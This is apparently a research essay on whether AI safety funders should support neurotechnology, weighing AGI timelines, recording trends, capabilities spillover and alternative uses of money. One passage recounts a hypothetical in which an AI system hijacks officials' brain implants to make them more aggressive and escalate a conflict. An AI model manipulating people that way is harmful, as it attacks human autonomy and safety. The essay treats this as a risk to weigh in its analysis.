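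The benefit therefore depends largely on who gets the technology. niplav thinks BCIs could be decisive if a company concerned about alignment gained a strong lead and supplied them only to safety organisations. That seems unlikely, because investors would want the company to sell to as many people as possible. Exclusive access would also give a small group unusual power, and its members might become, in niplav's words, "drunk with power". The workshop's organisers also worry that restricting access would increase inequality.

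Intelligence may also be the wrong thing to enhance. Many people who work on AI capabilities are already very intelligent. If they lack wisdom, making them more intelligent won't make their work less dangerous. But niplav considers the possibility that people come to worry about AI simply by encountering the right arguments. In that case, faster thinking might change some of these researchers' minds.

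### Influence over the user

Some medical implants already write to the brain as well as read from it. *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026) describes adaptive deep brain stimulation, in which an algorithm monitors brain signals and adjusts the stimulation to control a movement disorder. A similar device could do great harm if misused. In *Cause Area*, Cvitkovic imagines an AI system taking over implants that government officials use to control their impulses. The system makes the officials more inclined to take risks or retaliate, and a conflict escalates. niplav notes that people have long experience of resisting manipulation through speech, but brains did not evolve to resist an attack on their neurons.

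A device that can only read the brain avoids most of this danger. It could still show an AI system whether its attempts at persuasion were working, though Cvitkovic suspects that a system capable of using this information might not need it to cause a catastrophe. Collecting training data does not require write access, so a funder could insist on read-only devices without hindering the research much. That rule would exclude many kinds of enhancement, however. One commenter on the workshop thought the most promising kinds would need to both read from and write to the brain on a massive scale.

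People can misuse the technology without any help from AI. The proto.life interview *Social Media, Artificial Intelligence, and the Battle for Your Brain* (2023) discusses employers who exploit brain data and governments that use it for surveillance. Cvitkovic imagines a re-education camp that succeeds with 99% of its prisoners. He also thinks people could change their own values by accident, for example by using a device that helps them earn more but slightly reduces their empathy. None of this would speed up AI, but a funder who cares about humanity's long-term future should count it as a harm.

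### Is safety money needed?

Companies already have far more money for implants than safety funders could offer. PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026) counts $4.32 billion, including commitments, across 31 companies. Neuralink has raised $1.24 billion of it, and Merge Labs, founded in 2025, announced a first round of $252 million in January 2026. In September, Precision raised $250 million in a round that valued it at just over $1 billion, according to the New York Times, cited in *'The brain can recover': Ackman backs Precision Neuroscience* (Dina, 2026). The Foresight Institute's whole grant programme is about $3 million a year, less than a thousandth of the index's total.

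This money mostly pays for medicine. According to 钛媒体's *420亿估值背后* (2026), a Chinese overview of Neuralink, trial participants have used the company's implant to control cursors, robotic arms and, in July, a wheelchair, but the company has not yet proven it safe and effective enough for wide use. Precision plans to spend its new money on clinical work, regulatory review and preparing to sell its device. Live in the Future reports that Neuracle, a Chinese company, has commercial approval for an implant with eight electrodes. These products give patients back abilities that most alignment researchers already have. They are not designed to record moral judgments for training AI, help people follow an AI system's reasoning, or make a healthy person more intelligent.

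Musk has said that Neuralink's purpose is to aid AI alignment, but niplav could find no published account of how it would. AE Studio began developing BCIs hoping that enhanced people would be better at solving alignment. It has since moved towards working on alignment directly because it now expects powerful AI sooner.

A safety funder would add very little by paying for better electrodes. It could make more difference by funding experiments that companies have no commercial reason to run, such as testing whether a signal of disgust or fear improves a model trained on ordinary ratings. The headsets and watches needed for this test already exist, so little money would be lost if the signal proved useless.

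## Can the results arrive before highly capable AI?

A method for making AI systems safer does little good if developers have already trained and released those systems by the time it works. This problem led AE Studio away from brain-computer interfaces, and every funder of neurotechnology for AI safety has to consider it. Whether the research can be ready in time depends on how fast neurotechnology advances and how soon highly capable AI arrives, and experts disagree by decades about both.

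### When highly capable AI might arrive

AI forecasters sometimes disagree less than they seem to, because they are forecasting different events. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI system that could do all the programming at a leading AI company. It gives two median dates, mid-2028 and mid-2030. A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. An automated coder would not be AGI, since it might be poor at everything except software, but it would speed up the work that leads to AGI.

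The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, sets a much higher bar for AGI, which must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert expects this in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests) in 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. An expert who gave both median answers would therefore put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40%. The institute has also warned that, judging by recent benchmark results, its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

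Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, fall in between. In July 2026 its users expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system", which must pass harder tests, in October 2032. OpenAI also has a target date for an automated AI researcher, though companies set such targets partly to motivate staff and investors.

| Source | Event | Date |
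|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher (a target) | March 2028 |
| AI Futures Project | Automated coder | Mid-2028 and mid-2030 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

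Safety research probably needs to produce results somewhat before the dangerous system arrives. Developers decide how to train a system months or years before they release it, and they will want to test any new safety method on smaller systems first.

### How fast brain recording is improving

In 2011, Stevenson and Kording estimated the 7.4-year doubling time for neural recording. *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (2021) reported that the trend had continued at that rate, and that imaging had improved even faster. Calcium imaging, the most common kind, uses a microscope to film neurons that glow when active.

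Mineault and colleagues updated these trends by using a language model to find relevant papers and fitting a line to the logarithm of the number of neurons recorded since 1990. They found a doubling time of 5.2 years for electrodes and 1.6 years for imaging. Stevenson's latest estimate for electrodes is 6 years.

The choice of doubling time makes an enormous difference. If scientists can record *N* neurons today and want to record *M*, and the number doubles every *T* years, they will need

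*T* × log₂(*M*/*N*) years.

Going from 10,000 neurons to the 100 million in a mouse's brain takes 13.3 doublings. That would take about 98 years at a doubling time of 7.4 years, 69 years at 5.2 years, and 21 years at 1.6 years.

However, the methods don't all start from 10,000. Zanichelli and colleagues give the current records:

| Method | Neurons recorded at once | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
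| Electrodes | Several thousand | Sample only the cells close to each probe |
| Calcium imaging | About 1 million, in mouse cortex | Often only 1 to 30 images a second, so it misses many individual spikes |
| Voltage imaging | Tens of thousands, in zebrafish larvae | Fast enough to catch spikes, but only in short recordings |

Calcium imaging needs only 6.6 more doublings to get from a million neurons to a mouse's whole brain, which would take about 11 years. Mineault and colleagues are less optimistic, and expect imaging to reach 10 million neurons in 2035. At the same rate, it would need another five years to reach 100 million. Their date may be later because their trend line describes recordings in general rather than the largest ones. They expect electrode recordings of 10,000 neurons to become commonplace only in 2035.

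Even 2040 may be too early, because physical limits on recording from living mammals could end the trend. The trend also tracks only the number of neurons recorded, not how clear the signals are. A microscope that films a million neurons through scattered light may reveal less about each one than a smaller study would. Mineault and colleagues think researchers will increasingly improve signal quality instead of adding neurons.

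Faster recording also helps less than it seems, because exponential growth in data produces only steady improvement in digital twins. Meanwhile, the computing power used for AI doubles every 6 to 10 months, by one estimate.

Most of the safety proposals do not need every neuron in a brain. Mineault and colleagues think two to three hours of recording from one animal should be enough to model individual neurons in its visual areas, if researchers reuse a model core trained on data from other animals. The slow trends are a much bigger problem for emulating a mammal's brain from recordings of its activity.

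### How long new devices take to reach people

Cvitkovic's *Cause Area* (2022) estimated development times from the history of similar inventions. Surgeons first implanted prototype deep brain stimulators in the late 1960s, building on technology from heart pacemakers. In 1976, American regulators stopped sales until there was evidence from clinical trials. No company would run trials until neurologists had agreed on how to measure patients' improvement, so regulators approved the stimulators for tremor only in 1997, and for all cases of Parkinson's disease in 2002.

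Cochlear implants, which restore some hearing, took even longer. Surgeons first tried electrodes for this purpose in 1957, but 20 years later only 22 patients had prototypes. Regulators approved the implants for adults in 1984, when many deaf adults did not want them, and for children in 1990. By 2009, surgeons had implanted hundreds of thousands. Other inventions spread faster, such as the antidepressant Prozac, which reached the market 15 years after chemists first made it and became popular almost immediately.

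Cvitkovic estimated from such cases that a neurotechnology takes about 30 years to go from its first demonstration in people to wide adoption, and said he would not be surprised by 10 or 50. The cases vary a lot, and he acknowledged that he did not define adoption consistently.

Safety researchers may not have to wait for adoption, though. A scanner that detects moral judgments could provide training data from a few volunteers, even if it were never sold. Cvitkovic therefore counted only the time from laboratory work to a successful demonstration in people, typically 10 to 20 years. He suggested that, with concerted effort, technologies then in development could become useful for AI safety in that time. He considered ultrasound imaging the best candidate because prototypes had improved tenfold on functional MRI in resolution and sensitivity.

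Counting from 2022, that means 2032 to 2042. An automated coder would probably arrive before any of these technologies was ready, and the general AI system that Metaculus forecasts would arrive just as that period began. If the Forecasting Research Institute's experts are right, even the slowest of the technologies would be ready with several years to spare. But Cvitkovic's estimate assumes a concerted effort, and safety funders have so far spent only a few million dollars a year. If the effort starts in 2026, the range becomes 2036 to 2046.

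### Target dates for connectomes

A brain map requires no human trials, so its schedule depends mainly on microscopes, software and money. Several groups have proposed dates for a complete mouse connectome, but not all of these dates are the same kind of claim.

| Source | Product | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, for E11 Bio | Mouse connectome by light microscope | End of 2029 |
| IFP proposal | Male mouse after two years, five brains after five | End of 2028 and end of 2031, if funded from January 2027 |
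| *NeuroAI and Beyond* | Chip-based model of a fully mapped mouse brain | About 2031 |
| Wellcome's estimates, as adapted by Payne | Mouse connectome by electron microscope | 2038 to 2046, if begun in 2024 with one stage after another |

Payne's predicted date depends on E11 Bio's plan to increase its imaging volume tenfold every year. Five such increases would take it from the pilot sample to a whole mouse brain. But the data E11 published in October 2025 still came from the pilot, and to stay on schedule it would need to image about a cubic millimetre by the end of 2026. The IFP date comes from a proposal that still needs funding. *NeuroAI and Beyond* gives its date in a wish list and warns that its five-year aims may be too ambitious.

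Wellcome estimates 5 years for imaging, 2 for software to trace the neurons, and 7 to 15 for people to correct the tracing. Payne proposed PRISM partly to avoid the manual correction.

Researchers at Google are more cautious. In April, Januszewski and Rieger (2026) wrote in *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* that reconstructing a whole mammal's brain "remains far out of reach". They work mainly with electron microscopes, so they may underestimate what light microscopes and barcodes will achieve, but they have more experience making large maps than almost anyone. In September, Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced in *A connectomics milestone* the publication of the male fruit fly's complete map, the largest brain map so far, with 166,000 neurons. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, current projects in mice aim for 10 cubic millimetres, or 2–3% of the brain.

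Storage could also cause delays. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a mouse's brain would fill about an exabyte, a billion gigabytes. Payne says keeping the raw images in the cloud would cost over $1 billion, so software will have to process and compress them as they arrive. An error in that software could then be hard to fix without imaging another brain.

There is no comparable date for the human brain. The American government's BRAIN CONNECTS programme aims to map the whole human brain, but at a lower resolution than the mouse map, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*. In *From Pixels to Minds*, Jain and Lichtman (2026) say that the largest detailed samples cover a millionth of a human brain and that the work is "clearly just beginning". A funder can get a human map before AGI, as Byrnes would prefer, only if AGI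 is very far off or the map covers just a small part of the brain.

Cuts to public funding could delay even the work on the mouse. The New York Times (2025) reported that Congress cut the BRAIN Initiative's budget by 40% in 2024 and that President Trump signed a further 20% cut in March 2025. Together, the two cuts removed more than half of the initiative's budget.

### The workshop's rankings

The January 2023 workshop produced the only direct comparison of the routes by time and usefulness. Each group of participants ranked the six clusters on one measure, such as development time or impact on alignment. The clusters with the greatest expected impact were also those participants thought would take longest and be least likely to work. Mineault and colleagues report that the workshop identified emulation as potentially the most useful approach and the least feasible.

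Cyborgism was an exception, since participants expected it to be slow and difficult but not especially helpful. One commenter on the organisers' account disagreed, arguing that software for thinking alongside AI could arrive much sooner than implants and might speed up every other kind of research.

The rankings are weak evidence for how to spend money. They give only an order, so the slowest route could take one year or fifty years longer than the next slowest. Sixteen people took part, and different people ranked time and impact, so the pattern could partly reflect who joined which group. With only six clusters, two unrelated rankings can easily look related. A rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

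The questions also made the routes look better than they are. The group ranking development time had to assume that neuroscience would progress very well, and the group ranking impact had to assume success. But the general pattern is plausible even without the workshop's rankings, because a technology that captured more of what makes people trustworthy would probably have to measure and reproduce more of the brain.

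### How much is AI speeding up neuroscience?

The research could move faster than these schedules predict if AI does more of the work. Connectomics provides the best evidence, because researchers can count errors and hours. Jain and Lichtman note that the first worm connectome took a decade, whereas by 2021 researchers had completed eight in two years, a rate 40 times as fast. Better microscopes and automated slicing account for some of the speedup.

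More recent gains come directly from AI. Google's PATHFINDER software suggests ways to join fragments of neurons and checks whether the resulting shapes look realistic. Its developers report that it makes about a tenth as many errors as the previous best method when tracing axons (the long output fibres of neurons) in mouse cortex. They estimate that it could make proofreading a whole mouse brain up to 84 times faster than previously projected.

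Januszewski and Rieger then trained a second model on 1,795 axons to generate artificial axons, which human experts could not distinguish from real ones. Adding these to PATHFINDER's training data reduced its errors by another 4.4%. They calculate that this would save 157 person-years of proofreading on a mouse brain.

In *Autoproof*, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) used people's corrections to the male fruit fly's map to train software to make similar ones. They estimate it could provide 90% of the value of one kind of proofreading for a fifth of the cost. The software also attached 200,000 loose fragments to neurons, work that would have taken a person four years, but this made the map's connections only 1.3 percentage points more complete.

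Wellcome's schedule of 14 to 22 years includes 7 to 15 years of proofreading. If the same workforce proofread 84 times faster, that stage would take a month or two. The whole project would be only two to three times faster, taking a little over seven years, because imaging and tracing would take as long as before.

That calculation also assumes Wellcome's workforce, which would cost $2 billion a year. A smaller team would take longer. If 157 person-years is 4.4% of the remaining proofreading, the total is about 3,600 person-years, which would take a team of 500 about seven years. Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026) still call proofreading "the rate-limiting step" in detailed connectomics in *ConnectomeBench2*. They have released more than 700,000 expert decisions about corrections in mouse, human, zebrafish and fly tissue so that others can train better software.

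A finished map would still need interpretation, as the worm's map has shown. Jain and Lichtman hope that AI will find patterns that people cannot, and they propose to count a circuit as understood when a model can predict what happens if experimenters silence the circuit's neurons or cut its connections. This standard might suit neuroscience, but alignment researchers need more than accurate predictions. If a large model predicted a vole's attachment to its mate, engineers would still have to work out how the model did so before they could use it to build a reward function.

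AI will probably help least with the delays that held back earlier devices. Trials of deep brain stimulation were delayed for two decades because no company would run them, and cochlear implants spread slowly because many of the people they were designed for did not want them. Researchers must also wait for animals to grow up and observe implants long enough to learn whether they keep working.

#### Should funders wait for better AI?

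If AI will soon make neuroscience much faster, funders might do better to wait. The commenter who defended cyborgism suggested that building tools for AI-assisted research now may be more efficient than starting basic neurotechnology research at today's slower pace. The argument is fairly strong for data analysis, because researchers can reanalyse existing images when better software becomes available.

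The case for waiting is weaker for collecting data and building equipment, since software cannot trace neurons in tissue that nobody has imaged. The current tools also learned from human work. *Autoproof* used corrections from the fly project, and Google's artificial axons came from mouse tissue that people had already checked. If funders had waited for these tools, there would have been less data to train them on.

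A very fast AI neuroscientist could also help only so much with timing, because a system that could do ten years of neuroscience in one would probably be close to the kind of system that worries alignment researchers. It could still be useful if its developers restricted it to narrow tasks and waited for the results before building anything more powerful. But companies in a race might not wait, and researchers would have to trust its findings about how to make AI trustworthy.

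### Early results and long timelines

Some projects would produce useful results long before they finished. Marblestone and Payne promise a pilot image after a year. If that image covered part of the hypothalamus instead of the cortex, Byrnes could use it before anyone had mapped a whole brain. The workshop's organisers also saw an advantage in methods that measure the whole brain coarsely. Researchers have already used one such method, functional MRI, to reconstruct some of what people see or hear.

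But early results are useful for safety only if somebody can act on them, and experiments with brain data have not yet made a frontier model safer. If the workshop's participants were right, the approaches that finish first will also tend to be the least useful for safety.

Another reply is that funders should judge neurotechnology by how much it would help if AGI takes a long time. A connectomics grant made today won't make much difference if AGI arrives in 2029, but it could matter a great deal if AGI arrives in 2045. In the early case, the funder loses only the money and whatever else it could have bought. This is a good reason not to reject slow research just because the median forecast is early.

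Still, long timelines do not make every slow project worthwhile. Suppose a grant would let researchers produce a usable result in 2040 instead of 2045. If AGI arrives before 2040, the result is too late even with the grant. If AGI arrives after 2045, the result would be in time without the grant, although the grant would give alignment researchers five more years to use it. The grant turns a late result into a timely one only if AGI arrives between 2040 and 2045. If AGI were equally likely to arrive in any year from 2028 to 2057, the chance of that would be one in six.

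### Would a slowdown buy enough time?

A slowdown in AI development would give neurotechnology research more time to produce results, and the idea now has support from inside the industry. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, asked for "an extra year or two" in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

At current rates, two more years would let researchers record about 30% more neurons with electrodes and 2.4 times as many with imaging. That would improve their models but would not get them close to recording a whole mammal's brain. Two more years would matter more for the mouse connectome. If the earlier forecast for an automated coder moved from mid-2028 to mid-2030, researchers would have about six months to learn from the map before then, assuming E11 Bio met Payne's very ambitious target of late 2029.

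The two-year delay would help devices less. If the Metaculus date for a general AI system moved from October 2032 to October 2034, it would still fall in the first three years of Cvitkovic's original window. The delay would have to be about ten years to cover the whole window.

A slowdown that applied only to frontier models would probably not hold back connectomics much, because its tracing programs are specialised and need far less computing power. But the slowdown could delay the general AI systems that might help researchers interpret the resulting brain maps. Alignment researchers who study language models would also get the extra time, and they could use it immediately because the systems they study already exist.

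## How can a funder weigh benefit, spillover and delay against other uses of the money?

A funder who accepts that slow research can be worth supporting still has to compare its possible benefit with the harm it might do by speeding up AI. This is easier if both are in the same unit, such as percentage points of risk that AI causes a catastrophe:

net value = *p* × *B* − *a* × *c*.

Here *p* is the chance that developers have a working safety method in time only because of the grant, and *B* is how many percentage points that method would take off the risk. *a* is the number of months by which the grant brings dangerous AI forward, and *c* is the risk that each of those months adds.

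"In time" has to mean well before a system's release. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) cites a report for the US Department of Defense estimating that about 75% of safety-critical decisions occur early in a system's development.

The value of *a* is an average over everything that might happen. If there is a 5% chance that the research saves AI companies four months, *a* is 0.2 months. A funder should leave out any time the companies would have saved anyway through someone else's discovery.

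Suppose, using invented numbers, that *p* is 2%, *B* is 1 percentage point and *c* is 0.1 points a month. The expected benefit is 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 points, so the grant breaks even when *a* is 0.02 ÷ 0.1 = 0.2 months, or about six days. If the funder expects the grant to bring dangerous AI forward by more than that, the expected harm exceeds the expected benefit.

The break-even point is *p* × (*B* ÷ *c*). In this example, *B* ÷ *c* is 10 months, which means the funder thinks a successful method would be worth as much as ten more months to prepare for dangerous AI. The funder can make that judgment without knowing the total risk of catastrophe, which experts dispute.

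Six days would be a large effect for a small grant. If AI companies spend $300 billion a year, they spend about $5 billion in six days, or 5,000 times a $1 million grant. This is only a rough check, because a good idea can be worth far more than the research behind it cost. The same scepticism applies to *p*, since a 2% chance of reducing a global risk by a whole percentage point is a lot to expect from $1 million.

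Some people would use a smaller value for *c*. Sandberg describes an argument that safe superintelligence could protect people from other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, so every year without it is also risky. Someone who fully accepted this might set *c* at zero or below, and would then have no reason to worry about spillover that only affects timing. The formula leaves out changes in who builds powerful AI and how many developers there are. A funder would have to estimate those separately.

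### A steering-circuit map and an emulation project

The table applies the formula to two projects, each under two sets of assumptions. The inputs are again invented, and *c* is always 0.1 points a month.

| Project | *p* | *B* (points) | Benefit | *a* | Harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map of steering circuits | 1% | 1 | 0.010 | 2% chance of saving 2 months = 0.04 months | 0.004 | +0.006 |
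| The same map, if drives also help AI to learn | 1% | 1 | 0.010 | 10% chance of saving 2 months = 0.2 months | 0.020 | −0.010 |
| Emulation of a person | 0.1% | 20 | 0.020 | 10% chance of saving 6 months = 0.6 months | 0.060 | −0.040 |
| The same emulation, during a long ban on AGI | 1% | 20 | 0.200 | 10% chance of saving 24 months = 2.4 months | 0.240 | −0.040 |

The map does more harm than good if the chance that AI companies can use it is above 5%. Its value therefore depends heavily on whether Byrnes is right that companies need few of the brain's drives, or Marblestone is right that those drives may explain why brains learn so well. The chance that AGI will be brain-like has much less effect on whether the net value is positive. Halving that chance halves both *p* and *a*, which lowers the net value from 0.006 to 0.003 points.

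The emulation project's value depends mainly on *p*, the chance of finishing in time. *B* can't exceed the total risk, so if that risk is 20%, the 20 points in the table are the most an emulation could be worth, even if it removed all the risk. To break even, the project would need a *p* of at least 0.3%, three times the assumed value. Someone making small grants can do little to raise *p*, but can reduce *a* by paying for scans and leaving the rules of learning until later.

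In the last row, a ban on AGI makes the emulation project ten times as likely to succeed but also makes a leaked discovery more damaging, and the two changes cancel out.

Some projects have so little spillover that *p* hardly affects whether their net effect is positive. A study that uses existing EEG headsets to test whether a signal of disgust improves a model's training is unlikely to bring AGI forward at all, so the funder only has to decide whether it is a better use of the money than the alternatives.

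### Too late for safety, but not for AI companies

Critics of neurotechnology often say both that it is too slow to make AI safe and that it could speed AI up. For any given AGI arrival date, these objections usually weaken each other, because a discovery made after AGI arrives can't have helped anyone build it. Critics who raise both may be thinking of different dates. If AGI arrives in 2030, most of the research will be too late, but if it arrives in 2050, there will be plenty of time for spillover.

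Both objections apply in full only if AI developers can use partial results that safety researchers cannot. Suppose emulation research yields a useful learning rule at the start of 2040 and a complete emulated person at the start of 2055, and AGI is equally likely to arrive in any year from 2028 to 2057. There is a 40% chance that AGI arrives before either result, in which case the research makes no difference. There is a 50% chance that it arrives between the two, when the research can only have done harm, and a 10% chance that the emulation is ready in time. If safety researchers could use the partial results from the start of 2042, the chance of harm without benefit would fall to about 7%.

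AI companies may often benefit from research before safety researchers do, because they need only a component that improves performance, which they can check with ordinary tests. Safety researchers need to know whether a finding will still hold in a system much more capable than any they can study, and they have fewer staff and less computing power.

Emulating a whole person fits this description best, since the argument about partial emulation is that companies could use the parts long before anyone completed the whole. The description also fits NeuroAI projects that look first for ways to learn continually or from less data, and later for the source of human values. Large comparative studies of the cortex are similar. Research on curiosity and play may also fit, if companies can use those drives to train AI before anyone understands how people come to care about each other.

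Other kinds of research wouldn't help AI companies and safety researchers at such different times. A digital twin of the visual system would improve robustness and general performance at about the same time. A half-finished map of the brain circuits for parenting would be of little use to either group. An implant that moves a cursor does nothing for AI companies, and once its makers develop it into one that improves thinking, both groups could use it.

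A funder could ask applicants to name the earliest result an AI company could use and the earliest result a safety researcher could use, and to give a date for each. If the company could use its result ten years before the researcher could, the applicants should have to explain why the project is still worth funding.

### Testing for capabilities spillover

AI safety researchers have the same problem. Hendrycks and Mazeika use the term "capabilities externalities" for the increases in general ability that can come with a safety improvement. They suggest measuring how much a method advances a specific safety goal and how much it affects general performance, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image dataset.

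For example, anomaly detectors warn people when a system encounters something unusual. More accurate image classifiers tend to detect anomalies better, even when nobody designed them to. A method that improves detection only by making the classifier more accurate therefore adds no safety beyond what ordinary progress would bring. To pass the test, a method has to improve detection by more than the gain in accuracy would predict.

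This test is easy to apply to the experiments that trained vision networks to match brain activity. In Mineault and colleagues' simulation, this training made the networks harder to fool but also more accurate on ordinary images. Adversarial training, the standard defence, also makes networks harder to fool, but it reduces their accuracy on ordinary images and raises the cost of training. Hendrycks and Mazeika count adversarial training as a clear improvement in the balance between safety and capabilities, so it does better on their test than matching brain activity.

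However, they acknowledge that most image classifiers in real use have no adversarial training, because of those drawbacks. A company has little reason to adopt a safety method that makes its product worse unless regulators require it. A method with some spillover may be more widely used, so a funder that insisted on no spillover could pay for methods that nobody adopts.

The test can also guide the collection of brain data. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that training a model on users' preferences can simply make it more capable, since users prefer smarter models. They recommend modelling more lasting values, such as friendship and knowledge. A grant for a brain-computer interface would therefore have less spillover if the study recorded volunteers' responses to moral situations than if it recorded their responses to the quality of a model's code.

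#### Applying a questionnaire to a brain map

Hendrycks and Mazeika also wrote a questionnaire, the "x-risk sheet", in which researchers describe how their work affects existential risk. Unlike ImageNet accuracy, it can be used to assess a brain map. Six of the questions are about the balance between safety and capabilities. The table applies them to an imagined grant to map the parenting circuits in a prairie vole's hypothalamus.

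| Question | Answer for the vole map |
|---|---|
| How does the work improve safety more than general capabilities? | It might reveal how a brain makes an animal care for its young, which AI companies have little commercial reason to study |
| How could it speed up AI? | The same labels and tracing software would work on the cortex |
| Does it advance tasks that capabilities researchers usually work on? | Mostly not, though tracing neurons in images is a computer vision task |
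| Does it help with general goals such as efficiency, planning or learning to make decisions? | Possibly, because better reward functions could help AI systems learn |
| Does general intelligence or education strongly predict the ability in question? | Probably not, for parental care |
| Does the safety benefit come with, or result from, progress in other capabilities or in the study of AI? | Partly, because developers could use the findings only in AI that learns from rewards |

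The map works fairly well, but the answers give the funder only a rough idea of *a*. Hendrycks and Mazeika say no single answer is decisive and don't explain how to combine the answers into an estimate of time.

Researchers also assess their own work, and some of these assessments are more useful than others. In one of the sample sheets, for a paper that tests whether AI agents behave morally in text games, the researchers disclose that they made a language model generate text more efficiently, which helps capabilities, but add that other tools already did the same. From this, a funder can see what the spillover was and why it was probably small. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023), a conceptual paper, includes a sheet that lists only the speedup any comprehensive model of society might cause. This may well be true, but the sheet includes no specific details that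 a funder could check.

The sample sheets also cover only the work in the paper itself. In the sheet for adversarial training, Hendrycks and Mazeika mention that other researchers had used the technique to improve language models, but they leave the capabilities boxes unticked, partly because the original paper did not include that work. Under this rule, E11 Bio's barcodes would pass even if a company later used them to work out how the cortex learns. A funder of neurotechnology should count later uses by other people, since most of the risk comes from those uses, and should pay someone outside the project to look for them.

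#### Conditions for changing the order of technologies

Sandbrink and colleagues ask when a funder can expect to improve the order in which technologies arrive. In the peer-reviewed version of their paper, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), they say this requires being able to anticipate a technology's effects and change its timing, and conclude that both are sometimes possible.

Sandberg, one of their co-authors, gives more specific conditions. A protective technology should act directly on the danger, and people should be able to agree on whether it has worked. It is also more likely to succeed if it improves an established technical method than if it needs entirely new tools.

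The disgust study satisfies these conditions fairly well. It would add a signal to training methods that developers already use, and researchers could compare the resulting models with ordinary ones. The vole map does much worse here than on the questionnaire, because many uncertain steps separate a wiring diagram from a safer AI system. Emulation needs new tools at almost every stage. Sandberg cites human enhancement as a technology that is hard to evaluate because people disagree about what counts as an improvement.

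Sandberg also points out that a project needs only one willing funder, so a good project can go ahead even if most funders mistakenly reject it. But a harmful project can also go ahead if just one funder misjudges it. If ten funders consider it independently and each has a 10% chance of wrongly approving it, there is a 65% chance that at least one will fund it. A funder should therefore find out why others have rejected a proposal. It might reasonably ignore their objection that results would take too long, but it should take a shared concern about spillover more seriously.

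### Interpretability, governance and slower kinds of enhancement

A project can have positive net value and still be a poor use of money, so the funder also has to ask what the same money would do elsewhere.

Interpretability research is the most obvious alternative use of the money, since its methods already work on commercial models and need no new brain recordings. Hendrycks and Mazeika give a more general reason to prefer such work. They argue that many important safety problems are neglected and that researchers can make progress on them without advancing capabilities, contrary to some researchers' claim that studying long-term safety requires such advances.

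The best argument for funding neurotechnology over interpretability is that interpretability might show that a model has bad motives without showing anyone how to give it good ones. Extra money also achieves less in a crowded field. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers to consider how important, neglected and tractable a problem is, and what one more person's work would add. By their rough estimate, cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems and people can work together, is highly important and neglected but hard to make progress on. Research on the brain's social drives is probably much the same.

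A funder can use the same formula for AI governance, because a policy that delays dangerous AI makes *a* negative. If a grant has a 1% chance of causing a six-month delay, the expected delay is 0.06 months. At 0.1 points a month, that is worth 0.006 points, the same as the steering-circuit map in the table. A policy grant might cost $1 million, whereas the map would probably cost tens of millions. On these invented figures, the map would need a much higher chance of success to match the grant's value per dollar. A delay would also give slow research more time, so a donor who believes in neurotechnology has another reason to support governance.

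Some donors who doubt that alignment will be solved in time are interested in slower ways to make people more intelligent. One is to select embryos for genes associated with intelligence, though the resulting children couldn't do alignment research for at least two decades. Embryo selection has the same timing problem as emulation but reveals nothing about how brains learn, so its direct spillover should be close to zero. The children might still grow up to work for AI companies, and many people object to such selection on ethical grounds. But if a funder expects AGI to take 40 years and mainly wants wiser or more capable people by then, emulation is a risky way to get them.

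Existing funders mostly prefer work that could pay off sooner. Even the Foresight Institute, which supports neurotechnology, looks for results within one to three years. This preference makes sense if AGI is close. A funder preparing for a later AGI may find better opportunities in the slower work that others turn down, but only if that work also has little spillover.

### Does neurotechnology really compete with AI safety?

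Supporters think neurotechnology takes less away from other safety work than it seems to, partly because it employs different people. In *Cause Area*, Cvitkovic reports that almost no neurotechnologists work on AI safety, so a grant might bring in scientists who would not otherwise have contributed. The organisers of the January 2023 workshop warned that more money may not produce more skilled alignment researchers. If interpretability laboratories can't find good people to hire, extra money does little for them, and funding a neuroscientist is a better use of it.

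Critics reply that money is scarce too, so buying a new microscope leaves less for AI researchers even though it doesn't take staff from them. The British government's Alignment Project turned down more than 740 applications in its first round. Many were probably weak, but if even a tenth were good, a donor could find plenty of AI researchers to support before turning to neuroscientists.

The other reason is that neurotechnology is good for medicine. Cvitkovic calculates that neurological and psychiatric disorders caused about 21% of the world's disease burden in 2019, up from 16% in 1999. The 2019 burden was about 530 million disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each equivalent to one lost year of healthy life. Open Philanthropy valued a DALY at $100,000, so curing all these disorders would have been worth $53 trillion in that year alone.

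On that valuation, the benefits of the $150 million proposal to map five mammal brains would match its cost if it saved 1,500 healthy years, about three-millionths of one year's burden. However small that fraction is, a health funder would want to know how many healthy years the $150 million could save if spent on something else, and the size of the total burden is little help in estimating that. Cvitkovic lists several questions that researchers would have to answer before they could estimate the cost-effectiveness of neurotechnology, including how much people would benefit from better access to current treatments.

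Health funders may also pay for the research anyway. Cvitkovic estimated that non-drug neurotechnology received $4 billion a year, about half of it from governments and charities. Open Philanthropy gave about $6 million to Ed Boyden's neurotechnology laboratory in 2016 and 2018, apparently without aiming to get safer technologies first. If such funders would have paid for a project in full, a safety grant adds almost nothing. Supporters therefore can't claim both that health funders are eager to pay for a project and that it depends on safety money.

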